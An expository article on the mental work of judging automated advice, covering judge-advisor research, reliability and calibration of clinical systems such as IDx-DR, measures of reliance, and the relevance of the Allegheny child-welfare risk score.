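# The mental work of judging automated advice while making a decision

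## Automated advice and the extra decision it creates

Automated advice is a prediction, score or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. Hospital software may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or mark a suspicious spot on a scan, and software in a financial firm may propose how to invest a client's savings. The person still has to judge the case, but also has to judge the advice, which takes additional knowledge and effort.

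Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a case they invented with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) that is small and in a minor artery. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. This patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease. Small clots like this may not always need drugs, and the guidelines allow for the physician's discretion. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would hold off and monitor the patient closely. But the hospital's treatment recommender, which has been in routine use for more than five years and performs about as well as clinicians do, recommends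 full-dose anticoagulation.

Parker now has to judge the software as well as settle the medical question: whether its calculation gave enough weight to the earlier bleeding, whether its inputs included the patient's worry about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them, and whether its good five-year record holds for 75-year-olds with kidney disease. Parker may well end up monitoring the patient as first planned, but will still have had to decide what to do about the recommendation.

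Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, watched radiologists deal with disagreements between their own readings and the software's at a hospital they call Urbanside. One radiologist, Dr. T, read a chest scan himself before opening the software's results, which marked three possible nodules (small spots that can be cancer) that he had not flagged. He went back to the images, examined each mark, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

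### Judgement, advice, decision

Parker and Dr. T each made their own judgement, received advice, and then made a final decision. Psychologists have studied that sequence since 1995, when Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system, an experimental set-up for measuring how people use advice. Schultze et al. (2015) describe it as follows. A person called the judge makes a first judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement that may differ from the first. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) used the set-up to compare advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that combine the two.

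When the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate how far the judge moved towards the advice. The weight on advice is the final estimate minus the first estimate, divided by the advice minus the first estimate. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155, so the weight is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright.

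Himmelstein and Budescu report that people usually move, on average, 0.2 to 0.3 of the way from their first estimate toward the advice. But an average of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moves three tenths of the way, or from one in which seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. Some decisions do not allow a compromise. Parker could choose a short course of anticoagulants as a middle option, but a radiologist either reports a nodule or does not. For choices like the radiologist's, researchers record whether the person switched to the recommended option.

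Some products follow the same sequence. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, give the example of ClearRead Xray, which offers diagnostic advice after the physician has made a first reading and is used by hundreds of institutions in 13 countries. They also point out that advice can improve a decision only where it contradicts the first judgement. People also spend time reconciling the two in those cases.

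*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a growing share of clinical encounters in which the software reaches a conclusion before the physician examines the patient. A physician who sees that conclusion first has no independent estimate to compare it with. Timing probably affects behaviour too. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) reports that delaying the advice and showing it selectively made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also more likely to disregard correct advice.

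The experiments mostly cover the simpler situation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good automated advice from bad. Twenty used the sequential order, and 20 recruited novices. Most of the field evidence on professionals comes from medicine, and results from radiology may not hold for loan officers or social workers.

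### Judging the case and judging the advice

Domain judgement is the decision maker's judgement about the case itself, such as whether the patient has the disease. Judgement about the advice is the further judgement of how much weight the recommendation deserves in this case. In Hanhart and Zohar's version of this distinction, clinicians have always had to ask whether they are reasoning correctly about a patient, and algorithmic diagnosis adds the question "is this output reliable for this patient?" In their view, no amount of clinical experience can answer that second question.

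In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2020), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues had 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnose cases with a system that gave correct advice on some and incorrect advice on others. They followed the physicians' reasoning through interviews, questionnaires and recordings of them thinking aloud. The physicians monitored their own reasoning, as part of what psychologists call metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking), and separately monitored the system. Wrong diagnoses often came from a lapse in monitoring one or the other.

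Jussupow and colleagues also set out the four situations a physician can be in:

| | First judgement right | First judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Agreement: keep the judgement | Disagreement: accept the advice |
| **Advice wrong** | Disagreement: reject the advice | Agreement on an error: no conflict to prompt a second look |

The two disagreements call for opposite responses, and the physician must decide without knowing which one this is. Time pressure adds a further choice. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) note in *Algorithm Reliance* that workers who serve a queue of customers decide both whether to follow an algorithm's advice and how quickly. In their laboratory experiment, participants were more willing to use the advice when the queue was heavy.

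How much weight a recommendation deserves depends on its reliability and relevance. Reliability is how likely the advice is to be right for the kind of case at hand, which may differ greatly from the system's average accuracy. Relevance is whether the question the system answers and the information it used match the person's decision.

Advice can have either quality without the other. Suppose Parker's hospital had only a program that detects clots, and the program correctly marked the small clot on the scan. Parker would have a reliable finding but still not know whether someone with a history of bleeding should take an anticoagulant. The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score used in hundreds of American hospitals, has the opposite problem. Clinicians badly need to know whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But Hanhart and Zohar cite an outside evaluation by Wong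 and colleagues in which the model missed 67 percent of septic patients. Its AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the septic patient higher about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

### What the extra judgement costs, and how it goes wrong

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, observe that having an advisor creates an extra decision about whether to consult, follow or disregard its recommendation. This leads to what they call "cognitive burden", the recurring mental effort of evaluating advice and reconciling it with one's own judgement. They prefer the term to the older "cognitive load" because the effort returns with every recommendation and builds up over repeated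 use.

Burden in this sense is separate from the general workload of the task. The breast radiologists at Urbanside each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. They would have this workload even with the software switched off. The burden is the extra work when the software marks an image, which includes looking again, working out what the software might have detected, and deciding whether to change the report. A heavy workload makes the burden harder to bear because three minutes leaves little time for these steps.

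Advice can also make the work easier. The chest radiologists at Urbanside were relieved when they had found no nodules and the software found none either. So a system may add work and still save effort overall. The two effects are hard to measure separately, because people who report afterwards how demanding a task was tend to count both.

People can misjudge automated advice by following it when it is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting it when it is right and would have improved the decision (underreliance). Both terms describe what a person did in a particular case, whereas algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject or avoid automated advice even when it would improve decisions. A doctor who rejects one correct recommendation has underrelied on it but may not be averse to algorithms. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) traces the term "algorithm aversion" to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst,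 Simmons and Massey.

Not everyone is averse to algorithmic advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also describes algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. According to the same paper, aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

### Advice that nobody asked for

Hanhart and Zohar point out that doctors consult colleagues mostly when doubt is high, whereas an algorithm's output arrives on every case, before the doctor has asked for anything. A doctor who asks a colleague about a scan has already decided that the case needs help, has usually picked someone whose competence is familiar, and has asked the question that needs answering. These choices partly settle whether the advice will be reliable and relevant before the colleague replies. When output arrives on every case, the doctor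 has made none of these choices and has to judge the advice from scratch, even if the case was easy.

Advice on every case does have one clear advantage, because people do not ask for help when they are confidently wrong. Dr. V, a chest radiologist at Urbanside, kept going back to the software because it occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at and ignored. She would not have shown those scans to a colleague whom she called only when in doubt.

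Research on advice between people suggests that unsolicited advice is also received less well, though the results are mixed. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* combines a survey about recent conversations with a study of hypothetical scenarios. People who had not asked for the advice rated it as less useful and were less likely to act on it. In *Advise with Permission?*, Van Swol, MacGeorge and Prahl compared permitted advice, volunteered advice, and advice imposed after the recipient had declined it. Imposed advice did worst. Volunteered advice compared well with permitted advice, and people were clearly less willing to use it only when the task was highly personal. This suggests that people may not mind unsolicited advice from software unless they don't want it and can't avoid it. But the comparison is loose, because advice from a person can embarrass the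 recipient or feel like an order, and it is unclear how far a mark on a scan does the same.

Systems deliver their advice in different ways. Risk scores commonly run in the background on every patient. Image readers such as the one Dr. T used are what Hanhart and Zohar call assistive systems, whose output a clinician interprets. They contrast these with autonomous systems such as IDx-DR, which turns a photograph of the retina into a referral decision without a physician's review. Its output is automated advice only where a clinician still decides what to do with it.

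Advice from a language model can be solicited or unsolicited. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has solicited the answer, much as they would from a colleague. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the researcher Shaw warns that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them choose whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. But language models are also entering clinical documentation, where, as Hanhart and Zohar note, they may leave out or invent important details. A clinician checking a draft note faces much the same problem as one checking a mark on a scan.

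### From extra work to confusion and rejection

The causal claim at issue is that having to judge automated advice again and again, besides taking time, causes role confusion and algorithm aversion. Role confusion means that people are unsure what the system is for and what remains their own job. Algorithm aversion means that they turn against advice that would have helped them.

In Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, the physician Eric Topol and the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describe confusion about how best to use assistive tools as a central problem, with radiologists struggling to decide when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. At Urbanside, Lebovitz and colleagues saw confusion and frustration after disagreements with the software in all three departments they studied. In two of them, radiologists mostly ignored the software's results.

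The third department fits the claim less well. Its chest radiologists spent extra time investigating marks they did not understand, yet they were the ones who regularly used the results and praised the tool, so effort alone does not drive people away.

Cause and effect could also run in the opposite direction, since a doctor who doesn't know whether a tool is meant as a second reader or a safety net will find each of its outputs harder to weigh. People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to effort. Sometimes the advice is bad, and they are right to reject it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* offers another reason: overriding an algorithm can make a worker look skilled, so less able workers have a motive to override it even when it is right.

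A convincing test would therefore reduce the burden without changing the quality of the advice, and measure whether people accept more of it. Wolczynski and colleagues came close in a 2026 experiment in which a system withheld some of its financial advice, but they measured burden only after people had finished making their decisions.

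## Judging whether the advice is reliable for this case

Hanhart and Zohar describe a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who is checking a 58-year-old for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The patient has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years, with no history of retinopathy. IDx-DR, an autonomous system that reads retinal photographs, has returned a negative result. Regulators have cleared the system, the hospital has bought it and a published trial supports it, but the resident still has to judge how likely this result is to be right.

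To judge whether the advice is reliable for this case, the resident needs to know how often the system is right on average, and whether this patient or photograph differs from the ones used to calculate that average. Some systems also give a confidence score with their output. If the resident has read the photograph too, the last step is to combine the resident's own chance of being right with the system's.

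### Starting from the average record

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with expert readings of more detailed images. The system flagged 87.2 percent of the people who had more than mild diabetic retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not (its specificity).

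The resident has a result and wants to know the chance that the patient is sick. Neither figure gives that chance, which also depends on how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. Sensitivity, for example, is the share of sick people who get a positive result. The table applies the trial's figures to 1,000 patients at two illustrative clinics.

| | 5 percent have the disease | 25 percent have the disease |
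|---|---|---|
| Sick, and flagged | 44 | 218 |
| Sick, but cleared | 6 | 32 |
| Not sick, but flagged | 88 | 70 |
| Not sick, and cleared | 862 | 680 |
| **Chance of disease after a positive** | 33% | 76% |
| **Chance of disease after a negative** | 0.7% | 4.5% |

The system is equally accurate at both clinics, but a positive result is right about three times in four at one and only one time in three at the other. The second clinic has few sick patients, so false alarms from its many healthy patients outnumber the correct positives. A negative result is reassuring at both, though the remaining risk is about six times higher at the first clinic, where a larger share of patients are sick.

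A shortcut is to use odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (0.872/0.093), or about 9.4. At the second clinic the odds start at 1 to 3, and a positive result raises them to about 3.1 to 1, a probability of 76 percent. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.128/0.907, or about 0.14.

The resident therefore needs to know which column is closer to the clinic's own rate. In the trial, 198 of the 819 people with fully analysable results had the disease, or 24 percent, which is close to the 25 percent column. But Abràmoff and colleagues had recruited extra people at higher risk. Among the 500 who joined without this selection, 97 had the disease, or 19 percent. A clinic whose patients have milder diabetes could have a rate well below that.

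The record also depends on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a validation of IDx-DR 2.0 against three retinal specialists. For the same software and patients, sensitivity was 91 percent under one grading scheme and 68 percent under another.

Until the resident learns something that sets this patient apart, 4.5 percent (or the clinic's own figure) remains the best available estimate of the risk. Doctors use blood test results in the same way. Hanhart and Zohar are right that an average cannot show whether a result is correct for a particular patient, but they go too far in holding that published performance figures never justify relying on a result for an individual patient.

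### How this patient and this photograph differ

The next step is to look for anything that sets the patient apart. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The 58-year-old fits that description, but a teenager would not. Abràmoff and colleagues found that age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar control and trial site had no significant effect on sensitivity.

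That is some reassurance, but a model's errors can cluster in particular groups of patients, and 198 sick people are not many once they are divided into groups. For example, a detailed scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people in the trial. IDx-DR flagged 16 of them, or 84 percent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 97 percent. Comparing a patient with a smaller, more similar group gives a more relevant but less certain figure.

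In Hanhart and Zohar's example, the photograph is the weak point because it is only just good enough for the system to accept. IDx-DR uses a separate program to check image quality before looking for disease. If that program rejects a photograph, the resident gets no result and should not take this as a sign that the patient is free of the disease. In the trial, 33 people ended up with unusable photographs, and ten of them had the disease.

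A barely acceptable photograph is harder to deal with, because the system returns an ordinary result. The trial's sensitivity of 87.2 percent is an average over all the photographs that passed, including the sharp ones. Suppose sensitivity drops to 60 percent for photographs near the limit and specificity stays the same. At the clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease, a negative result would then leave a risk of about 13 percent instead of 4.5 percent. The 60 percent is invented to show how much the risk could change, and the resident can't work out the real figure from the published average.

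Poor photographs are common in some settings. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's use with 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not get a full set of images for 10.5 percent of them, and the system rejected the images of another 26.1 percent. In the American trial, where staff could retake photographs and use drops to widen the pupils, 96 percent of people got a result. The German study did not allow drops or retakes after a rejection.

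The patients without a result were older on average and had smaller pupils. Whether the system gave a result also depended on who held the camera. It rejected 47 percent of the image sets on a medical student's first day and none by the fourth day.

The quality check mostly agreed with human experts, but 2.8 percent of all images passed it even though eye doctors considered them unreadable. When the system gave a grade, the grade exactly matched a full eye examination in 54 percent of patients, overstated the disease in 41 percent and understated it in 5 percent. A doctor at that hospital would have had more reason to suspect that a grade was too high than too low.

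Differences that look trivial to a person can change whether a language model answers a question correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions.

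Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than randomly chosen easy questions, because each group started from one that some model had already got wrong. Even so, someone who has seen a model answer a question correctly can't assume that it will get a near-identical one right. A similar error in a summary of a patient's history would be much harder to notice than a miscounted mug.

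### What a confidence score measures

Many systems attach a confidence score, such as 94 percent, to their output. The score is calibrated if the system is right in about 94 of every 100 cases it marks 94 percent. A calibrated score can still be useless for judging a single case. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and marks every case 90 percent, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish the cases it got wrong from the ones it got right.

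A useful confidence score is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity. The paper uses a mathematical model to show that people can make better decisions with a less accurate system if its scores better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It then tests this prediction in an experiment where people make visual judgements with a system's help.

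A less accurate system can lead to better decisions if its confidence shows when to rely on it. Imagine a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of case. One system is right in 90 of 100 cases and reports the same confidence in all of them, so the doctor does best by always following it and gets 90 right. Another system is right in only 85. It reports high confidence in 80 cases, of which it gets 79 right, and low confidence in the other 20, of which it gets 6 right. The doctor can follow it on the 80 and use her own judgement on the other 20, where she gets 16 right, for a total of 95.

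This works only if the scores stay meaningful for the case at hand. A typical image classifier calculates a score for each possible answer and scales the scores so that they add up to 100 percent. If the possible answers are "disease" and "no disease", the scores measure only how well the image fits one answer compared with the other. The classifier has no third answer for an image unlike anything in its training data. A new camera might tint photographs in a way that raises the score for "no disease", and the system would then return a high score that had little to do with the patient's retina.

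Developers check calibration on a set of test images, so the check holds only for images like those. Hanhart and Zohar give the example of a model that returns a score of 0.94 although its scores are systematically off for a certain group of patients, imaging device or level of image quality. A doctor cannot count on unfamiliar images to lower the score, but they often do. Hanhart and Zohar therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a clinician cannot tell from a score that the system has left the range on which its makers validated it. A separate check on the input, such as the quality program in IDx-DR, helps with the problems that its developers anticipated.

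Hanhart and Zohar also worry about how high scores affect doctors. Clinicians tend to slow down when they feel unsure, such as when a spot on the retina looks ambiguous. A high score beside the image may remove the hesitation that would have made them look again. Their argument is not an experimental result, but it gives a reason to treat a high score as information about the software rather than reassurance about the patient.

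### One's own chance of being right

Doubts about the system justify overruling it only if the doctor is likely to do better, which is not safe to assume. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found 33, 34 or 73 percent of the disease that the reference standard would have detected. So if the resident looks into the patient's eye and sees nothing wrong, that is less reassuring than it might seem.

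People often misjudge their own performance. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 online participants logic questions to answer first alone and then with advice from a system that was right about two thirds of the time. After six questions, the participants estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the system's answer in 32 percent of disagreements, while those who estimated correctly had switched in 53 percent. The overestimators' final answers were also less accurate (45 percent against 61 percent).

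The result may partly reflect how He and colleagues formed the groups, rather than overconfidence making people reject good advice. Someone who rejects good advice for any reason will score lower, and a low score makes it more likely that their estimate was too high.

He and colleagues also tried a tutorial that showed participants the right answers and explained their mistakes. It made participants' estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then handled disagreements with the system somewhat better, though the evidence for this was weak. Among those who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73 to 55 percent. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have left this second group feeling superior to the system. Chance probably explains part of both changes, because people who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score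 closer to average on the next six.

Using a system can distort how people judge their own performance. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which people solved problems from the American law school admission test with AI help. Their scores went up, but they greatly overestimated how well they had done. A doctor who has worked with a good system for years may therefore find it hard to tell how often she would be right without it.

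People who know how accurate they are overall still have to judge whether they are right in a particular case. For example, a doctor who knows that she is right 80 percent of the time must still judge whether she is wrong about today's patient.

### Combining the two judgements

Suppose a question has a yes or no answer, a doctor is right in 77 percent of cases and a system in 90 percent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one is right. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.90 × 0.23, or 20.7 percent, of all cases. The reverse happens in 0.10 × 0.77, or 7.7 percent. So the system is right in about 73 percent of disagreements, and a doctor who knows nothing else should follow it.

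But the doctor usually knows something else about the case. If it is especially clear, of a kind she gets right 97 percent of the time, and the system's chance of being right is still 90 percent, then the system is right in only about 22 percent of such disagreements, so she should keep her own view. When errors are independent and both possible mistakes are equally bad, the rule is to side with whoever is more likely to be right about this kind of case. If missing a disease is much worse than an unnecessary referral, it can make sense to refer the patient even when the disease is unlikely.

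Agreement between the doctor and the system is also informative. With the original figures, both are right in 69.3 percent of cases and both are wrong in 2.3 percent, so a shared answer is right about 97 percent of the time. That figure is lower if the same problems cause both to err, as when a cataract blurs the retina for doctor and camera alike, or if the doctor saw the system's answer first and it influenced hers.

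Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this reasoning into a benchmark. They imagine a perfectly rational decision maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the system's recommendation. This decision maker knows how likely the judgement and the recommendation are each to be right given everything visible about the case, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The resulting average payoff, R, is the most that anyone could achieve by choosing between the two. The baseline, R₀, is the average payoff from always following the person or always following the system, whichever is higher. R − R₀ is therefore the most that judging case by case can add.

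Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about 100 patients. For 60 of them the photograph is clear, and the system is right 80 percent of the time. For the other 40 it is blurred, and the system is right 30 percent of the time. Always following the system gives 60 right decisions and always following the doctor gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The rational decision maker follows the system on the clear photographs and the doctor on the blurred ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right decisions.

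Now suppose that the doctor follows the system for 70 of the 100 patients but pays no attention to the quality of the photographs. She will get about 54 right, fewer than if she had always followed it. Guo and colleagues split her shortfall of 22 into two parts. The best possible result for someone who follows the system 70 times is 72, so following it ten times too often costs 4 decisions. They call this reliance loss. The remaining 18 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the system on the wrong patients. (They also divide both losses by R − R₀, here 16, so that they can compare different experiments.)

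Following advice too often is a different error from following it on the wrong questions, and reanalysing published experiments with this distinction changed the account of what went wrong. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. They followed its advice too often, but most of their loss in performance came from accepting it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision maker would have gained little by adding their judgement to its advice.

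Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of overreliance as following advice that turns out to be wrong. A recommendation with a 76 percent chance of being right will be wrong about one time in four, and a doctor who follows it on that occasion may have been unlucky. They instead define overreliance as following a system more often than the rational decision maker would. This definition is fairer to the doctor, but applying it requires records of many decisions with known outcomes. Researchers and hospitals can use it to assess how people use a system, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do for a particular patient.

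### How physicians weigh the advice in practice

Physicians do not run these calculations during a consultation. The think-aloud study by Jussupow and colleagues shows what they do instead. The experiment is about six years old, and its software gave a verdict without an explanation or a confidence score, so physicians might respond differently to newer systems.

Participants decided from a lung scan whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The main group was 47 novices, either medical students or doctors in their first year of practice. Each diagnosed one patient without advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The researchers had told them the advice was 90 percent accurate. They had picked clear-cut cases in which the scan and a table of lung measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone who checked the evidence carefully had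 a chance of catching the wrong advice.

The novices were right 77 percent of the time without advice, 90 percent with correct advice and 55 percent with incorrect advice. To explain the differences, Jussupow and colleagues looked at how the physicians monitored themselves and the system. Physicians could monitor themselves by relying on a general sense of competence or by going back over their reasoning. They could monitor the system by relying on a general belief in its ability or by working out why it gave the answer it did. They combined self-monitoring and system-monitoring in five patterns.

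| Pattern | What the physician did | When it led to the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation** | Found that the advice matched an independent reading, or built the reading on the advice | Usually, if the reading was independent; otherwise only if the advice was right |
| **Belief conformity** | Compared general faith in oneself with general faith in the system, without rechecking the evidence | If the more trusted side was right |
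| **Self-justification** | Went back over the evidence for the first judgement only | If the first judgement was right |
| **System-justification** | Looked for evidence in favour of the advice, or for a fault that would explain it away | If the advice was right, or if it really was wrong |
| **Active consideration** | Re-examined the evidence for both answers | Usually |

One novice recognised COPD correctly, then saw that the software disagreed. She compared the tool's accuracy with her own and changed her answer without looking at the scan again. This was reasonable given what the researchers had told her. As calculated earlier, when a physician who is right 77 percent of the time disagrees with a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the system is right in 73 percent of cases. Her mistake was to rely only on these averages, when the scan could have shown her that this was one of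 the 27 percent of disagreements in which the system is wrong.

Looking at the evidence did not always help, because some physicians looked only for what they wanted to find. One had seen clear signs of COPD but settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed compatible with the software's "no COPD". Another decided that the software must have erred because of a single lung-density value. She was right to reject the advice, but nothing was wrong with that value. Physicians who explained advice away like this felt confident and satisfied, but they could dismiss correct advice just as easily in the same way.

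A participant who used active consideration monitored both herself and the system. She deliberately read the scan before looking at the advice. When the advice conflicted with her reading, she admitted she was confused, went through the images again from top to bottom looking for anything that might support the software's answer, and then kept her diagnosis.

Jussupow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 more novices, who saw the advice only after the scan and the measurements. Fewer of them built their reading on the advice, but more ignored it when it conflicted with their own reading. They also tested 12 radiologists, who averaged about nine years of experience. None of the radiologists built their reading on the advice. Ten of the 12 were right without advice, and two thirds were right when the advice was wrong. They ignored correct advice more often than the novices did, though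 the group is too small for firm comparisons.

In *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making*, Jussupow predicts that people who are good at spotting their own errors are also better at using advice, and describes a plan to test this with data from 117 medical students and doctors.

Since the advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, Jussupow and colleagues also estimated how accurate the novices would be with advice that was right 90 percent of the time. They estimated about 87 percent, well above the 77 percent the novices managed alone but slightly below what they would get by always following the system. Even that estimate may be too high, because it assumes the novices would catch rare errors as often as they caught frequent ones, and people tend to become less watchful when a system is usually right.

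## Judging whether the advice is relevant to this decision

Even a very reliable system can give advice that has little bearing on the decision. The system may predict a different outcome from the one that matters, lack facts that the person knows, assume different goals or options, or repeat what the person has already taken into account. An accuracy figure doesn't show any of these problems, so someone who knows how often a system is right must still judge whether its advice is relevant to the decision.

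The most detailed field evidence comes from child welfare. When someone phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener notes the allegations, looks up the family in public records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given them a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) explains that the records hold hundreds of data elements, which screeners found hard to use systematically on each call. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey that found 11 American states using predictive analytics in child welfare and another 15 that had considered it.

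For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny office. They listened in on 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), the same team showed 12 of these workers ideas for redesigning the tool. Thirteen people in one office are a small sample, but they had used the score on real families, and some had done so since it was introduced.

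### A different outcome

The Allegheny score predicts how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years, but the workers mostly want to know whether the child is safe now. In the companion study, Kawakami and colleagues asked five workers about this difference, and all five agreed that the tool predicts a different kind of risk from the one they judge. One of them noted that a child can be at risk of removal without being at risk of harm, or at risk of harm without being at risk of removal.

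A supervisor described 15- and 16-year-olds who get high scores when the only complaint is that they skip school. The supervisor thought the scores were high because of the families' past contact with public programmes. Such a score might be right if the county often removes teenagers from families like these, but it gives the supervisor no reason to think that the teenager in a particular case is in danger today.

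Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm because the agency itself carries it out. One screener observed that the agency's involvement is bound to raise the risk of removal, since nobody else can remove a child. A high score therefore partly predicts what the agency will do. It also does not show that an investigation would help, because it predicts what will happen to a family without estimating how much an investigation would change that.

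The county chose a distant outcome because screeners concentrate on the allegation in front of them, and the designers wanted the score to add a longer view that a single phone call can't give. Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers accepted this in principle but could not tell how to combine a two-year forecast with a judgement about today. Others thought that screening families for long-term risk was not their job. So a prediction of a different outcome can still be useful, but only if the person knows how that outcome relates to the one at stake and how much each should count.

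The same problem has come up outside Allegheny County. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a child welfare department in Colorado that was introducing a similar score, which also ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal. Teams there spent about ten minutes on a case, mostly discussing its risk factors, and one of the visiting researchers said it was a challenge to fit a bare number into that routine. Kawakami and colleagues also cite a study by Holten Møller and colleagues of job-placement offices, where data scientists wanted to predict each person's risk of long-term unemployment but caseworkers wanted quite different kinds of help.

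A mismatch between a tool and the decision it is used for can affect medical treatment. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer coming back in patients who have completed curative treatment. In one study, researchers used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

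### Facts the system lacks

A system can predict the right outcome and still miss something the person knows. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool's inputs wrongly included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the workers sent the case for investigation.

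Sometimes the person knows something that changes what the system's data means. Each earlier report about a family tends to raise the Allegheny score, but parents in a custody battle may report each other repeatedly. A screener who has talked to the people involved may recognise these reports as retaliation, while the tool has only their number and broad type.

Kawakami and colleagues point out that many laboratory experiments leave out this kind of knowledge. In these experiments, the system has all the relevant information the participant has, and often more. Participants therefore have fewer good reasons to override it than a screener who has just spent half an hour on the phone, so the results may make deference look wiser than it would be in an office like Allegheny's.

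### Other goals or options

A recommendation to act depends on a prediction, on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and on what the person is able to do. Sax, Sturmer and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation*, interviewed eight emergency physicians and surveyed 67 about a planned tool for estimating the risk that a patient with acute heart failure will have a severe adverse event within 30 days. The physicians differed in how much risk they would accept when sending a patient home.

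Suppose the tool estimates a patient's risk of a severe event at 8 percent. One physician thinks that sending home a patient who then has a severe event is nine times as bad as admitting one who would have been fine. If the first mistake is k times as bad as the second, the threshold for admission is 1/(1 + k). Her threshold should therefore be 10 percent, so she sends this patient home. Her colleague thinks the first mistake is 19 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 5 percent, and admits the patient. They reach different decisions even though they agree about the risk and how far to trust the tool. If the software reported only "admit" instead of the 8 percent, it would apply a threshold without showing whose judgment it reflects.

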